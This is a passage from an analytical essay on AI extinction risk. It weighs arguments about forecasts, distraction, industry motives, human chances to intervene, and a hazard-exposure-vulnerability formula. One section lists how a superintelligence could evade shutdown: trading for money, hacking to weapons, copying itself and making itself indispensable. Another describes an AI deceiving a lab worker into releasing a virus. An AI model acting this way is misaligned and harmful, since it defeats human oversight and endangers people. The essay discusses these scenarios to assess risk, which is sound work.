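They also argue on political grounds that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, especially if the restriction is costly, while someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody one. They write that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't accuse forecasters of bad faith or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

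The usual reply is that ignorance doesn't make a risk zero. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, list "we are unsure, so don't worry" among the common mistakes of sceptics, and point out that people can prepare for things that are hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. The comparison with aliens is also unfair in one respect, because companies are spending enormous sums to build superhuman AI, while nobody is trying to bring aliens here.

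A government that ignores the estimates still implicitly relies on one when it decides whether to restrict AI. Suppose a restriction would cut the chance of extinction this century by a tenth, in a world of 8.3 billion people. If the chance is 0.4%, the restriction saves 3.3 million lives on average. If it is 3%, it saves about 25 million. A restriction that caused a million deaths by delaying new medicines would save more lives than it lost at either figure. One that caused 10 million deaths would do so only if the chance of extinction were above about 1.2%, so a government that rejects it for this reason is assuming that the true figure is lower.

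Governments therefore don't need a precise estimate to justify cheap precautions, such as inspections or better reporting of accidents. For very expensive ones, they need to know roughly how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest here, because serious forecasters fall on both sides of the threshold. But both sides can appeal to freedom. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who is very sceptical of these predictions, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Those people haven't consented to the risk any more than a company consents to a restriction.

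AI researchers seem willing to act without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### Do the warnings distract from other harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination, false information and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues divide this argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and makes companies and politicians focus on the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

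Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. The researchers acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

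Their evidence is from before 2026, and the subject has become much more prominent since, so the distraction may have grown. The evidence also covers only harms from AI, whereas Harford worries that the industry distracts people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A rise in interest in AI ethics does not address that worry.

Even if the warnings are a distraction, they could be true. A government that neglected discrimination for fear of extinction would have its priorities wrong if extinction were very unlikely, but perhaps not otherwise. The objection therefore depends on how large the risk is, which can't be determined by showing that the warnings distract from other problems.

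### Do they serve the companies?

The charge that predicting catastrophe is good for business is mainly about why people make the prediction. Véliz suspects that some do so partly as a marketing strategy, and she warns of companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk". Others fear that the warnings will lead to rules only large companies can afford to follow.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that many people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, including academics and politicians, had no such interest. Industries that cause harm have also usually played down that harm, as tobacco companies did. Convincing the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to sell it, because it invites regulation. A large company might still take that risk if strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals more.

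Motives matter when an estimate rests only on the word of the person who gives it. Hubinger didn't show how he reached 10%, so readers have to consider what he knows and what he might gain. Motives matter much less for an argument like Carlsmith's, whose premises anyone can examine. The same suspicion applies to people who deny the danger. Nick Clegg dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative while he was a senior executive at Meta, which had reasons to avoid regulation.

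### Would people have many chances to stop it?

This objection does bear on whether the claim is true, because if it is right, a dangerous system would have to get past people several times. In Swoboda and colleagues' version, people could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the first of these points, answering the danger of a doomsday computer with "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mostly because of misuse.

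Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would have much chance to stop a superintelligence once it exists. Such a system could make money by trading, hack its way to weapons, copy itself to many places and make itself too important to switch off. This argument is convincing if the system is as capable as they suppose, but they largely define it to be that capable. A system that was brilliant at research but poor at deception might fail at several of these steps.

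They see more hope in not building it. That requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to make it. In 2023, no leading company joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute called for. The record since then is mixed. Prothom Alo reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls, but also that Anthropic had removed its pledge to stop development if it could not control the risks. In June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, though only after their release. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a release on safety grounds by 2030.

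People do sometimes intervene when they have the chance, at least for short periods, which is a reason to lower Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of disempowerment. It doesn't bring the risk to zero, because people who can intervene may not, and any sensible estimate already includes the possibility that they will act in time.

A related objection is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or greed, so addressing those failings would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every careless decision counts as a failing, the claim is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. To find out which failings matter most, researchers would have to study the disasters those failings might cause.

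### Grave danger without extinction

Many people who reject the extinction figures still worry about AI. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable, but he also wants governments to regulate. LeCun, who thinks people exaggerate the risk of a takeover, told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because people will get nearly all their information through it. Such control would be a form of disempowerment with humans in charge.

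The forecasts also show that a survey question about extinction alone would miss other risks. In 2022, superforecasters were less worried than specialists about extinction, but in 2026 they gave the smaller AI disaster a 70% chance of happening by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert also saw about a 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, a group that includes the United States, India and Germany, would become authoritarian by 2040.

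### One scenario in three parts

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A forecast of extinction can hardly meet that standard as a whole, but parts of it can. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk:

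R = H × E × V

H is the probability of the hazard, E is the exposure (the value of what is at stake), and V is the vulnerability (how much of that value the hazard would destroy).

In one scenario, an AI system tricks a laboratory worker into making and releasing an engineered virus. The exposure is 8.3 billion people, with little disagreement except over whether to count future generations. If the chance of a release this century is 10% and the virus would kill one person in 20, the expected loss is 0.1 × 8.3 billion × 0.05, or about 42 million lives.

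The hazard is disputed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a smarter version of today's systems fooling someone into building a virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares building a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The pieces have to go together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake ruins the whole thing. Larsen is talking mainly about deception and Xing about biology, so both could be right, in which case many attempts would fail.

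For extinction, vulnerability is just as important. An average of one death in 20 could describe a virus that would certainly kill 5% of humanity, or one with a 5% chance of killing everybody. The formula gives 42 million for both, but only the second could end the species. RAND's researchers could not rule out extinction, though they thought isolated survivors would be hard to reach.

Benthall argues that these questions belong to virology and public health more than to AI. If such a virus is possible, AI may only bring it forward by a few years, and people who fear it should ask for stronger public health institutions. He understates how much a few years could matter, since a vaccine factory or a system for detecting outbreaks might be ready by then. But his advice is useful even if people disagree about the source of the threat, because better detection would reduce the vulnerability whether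 the virus came from an AI system, a terrorist or an animal.
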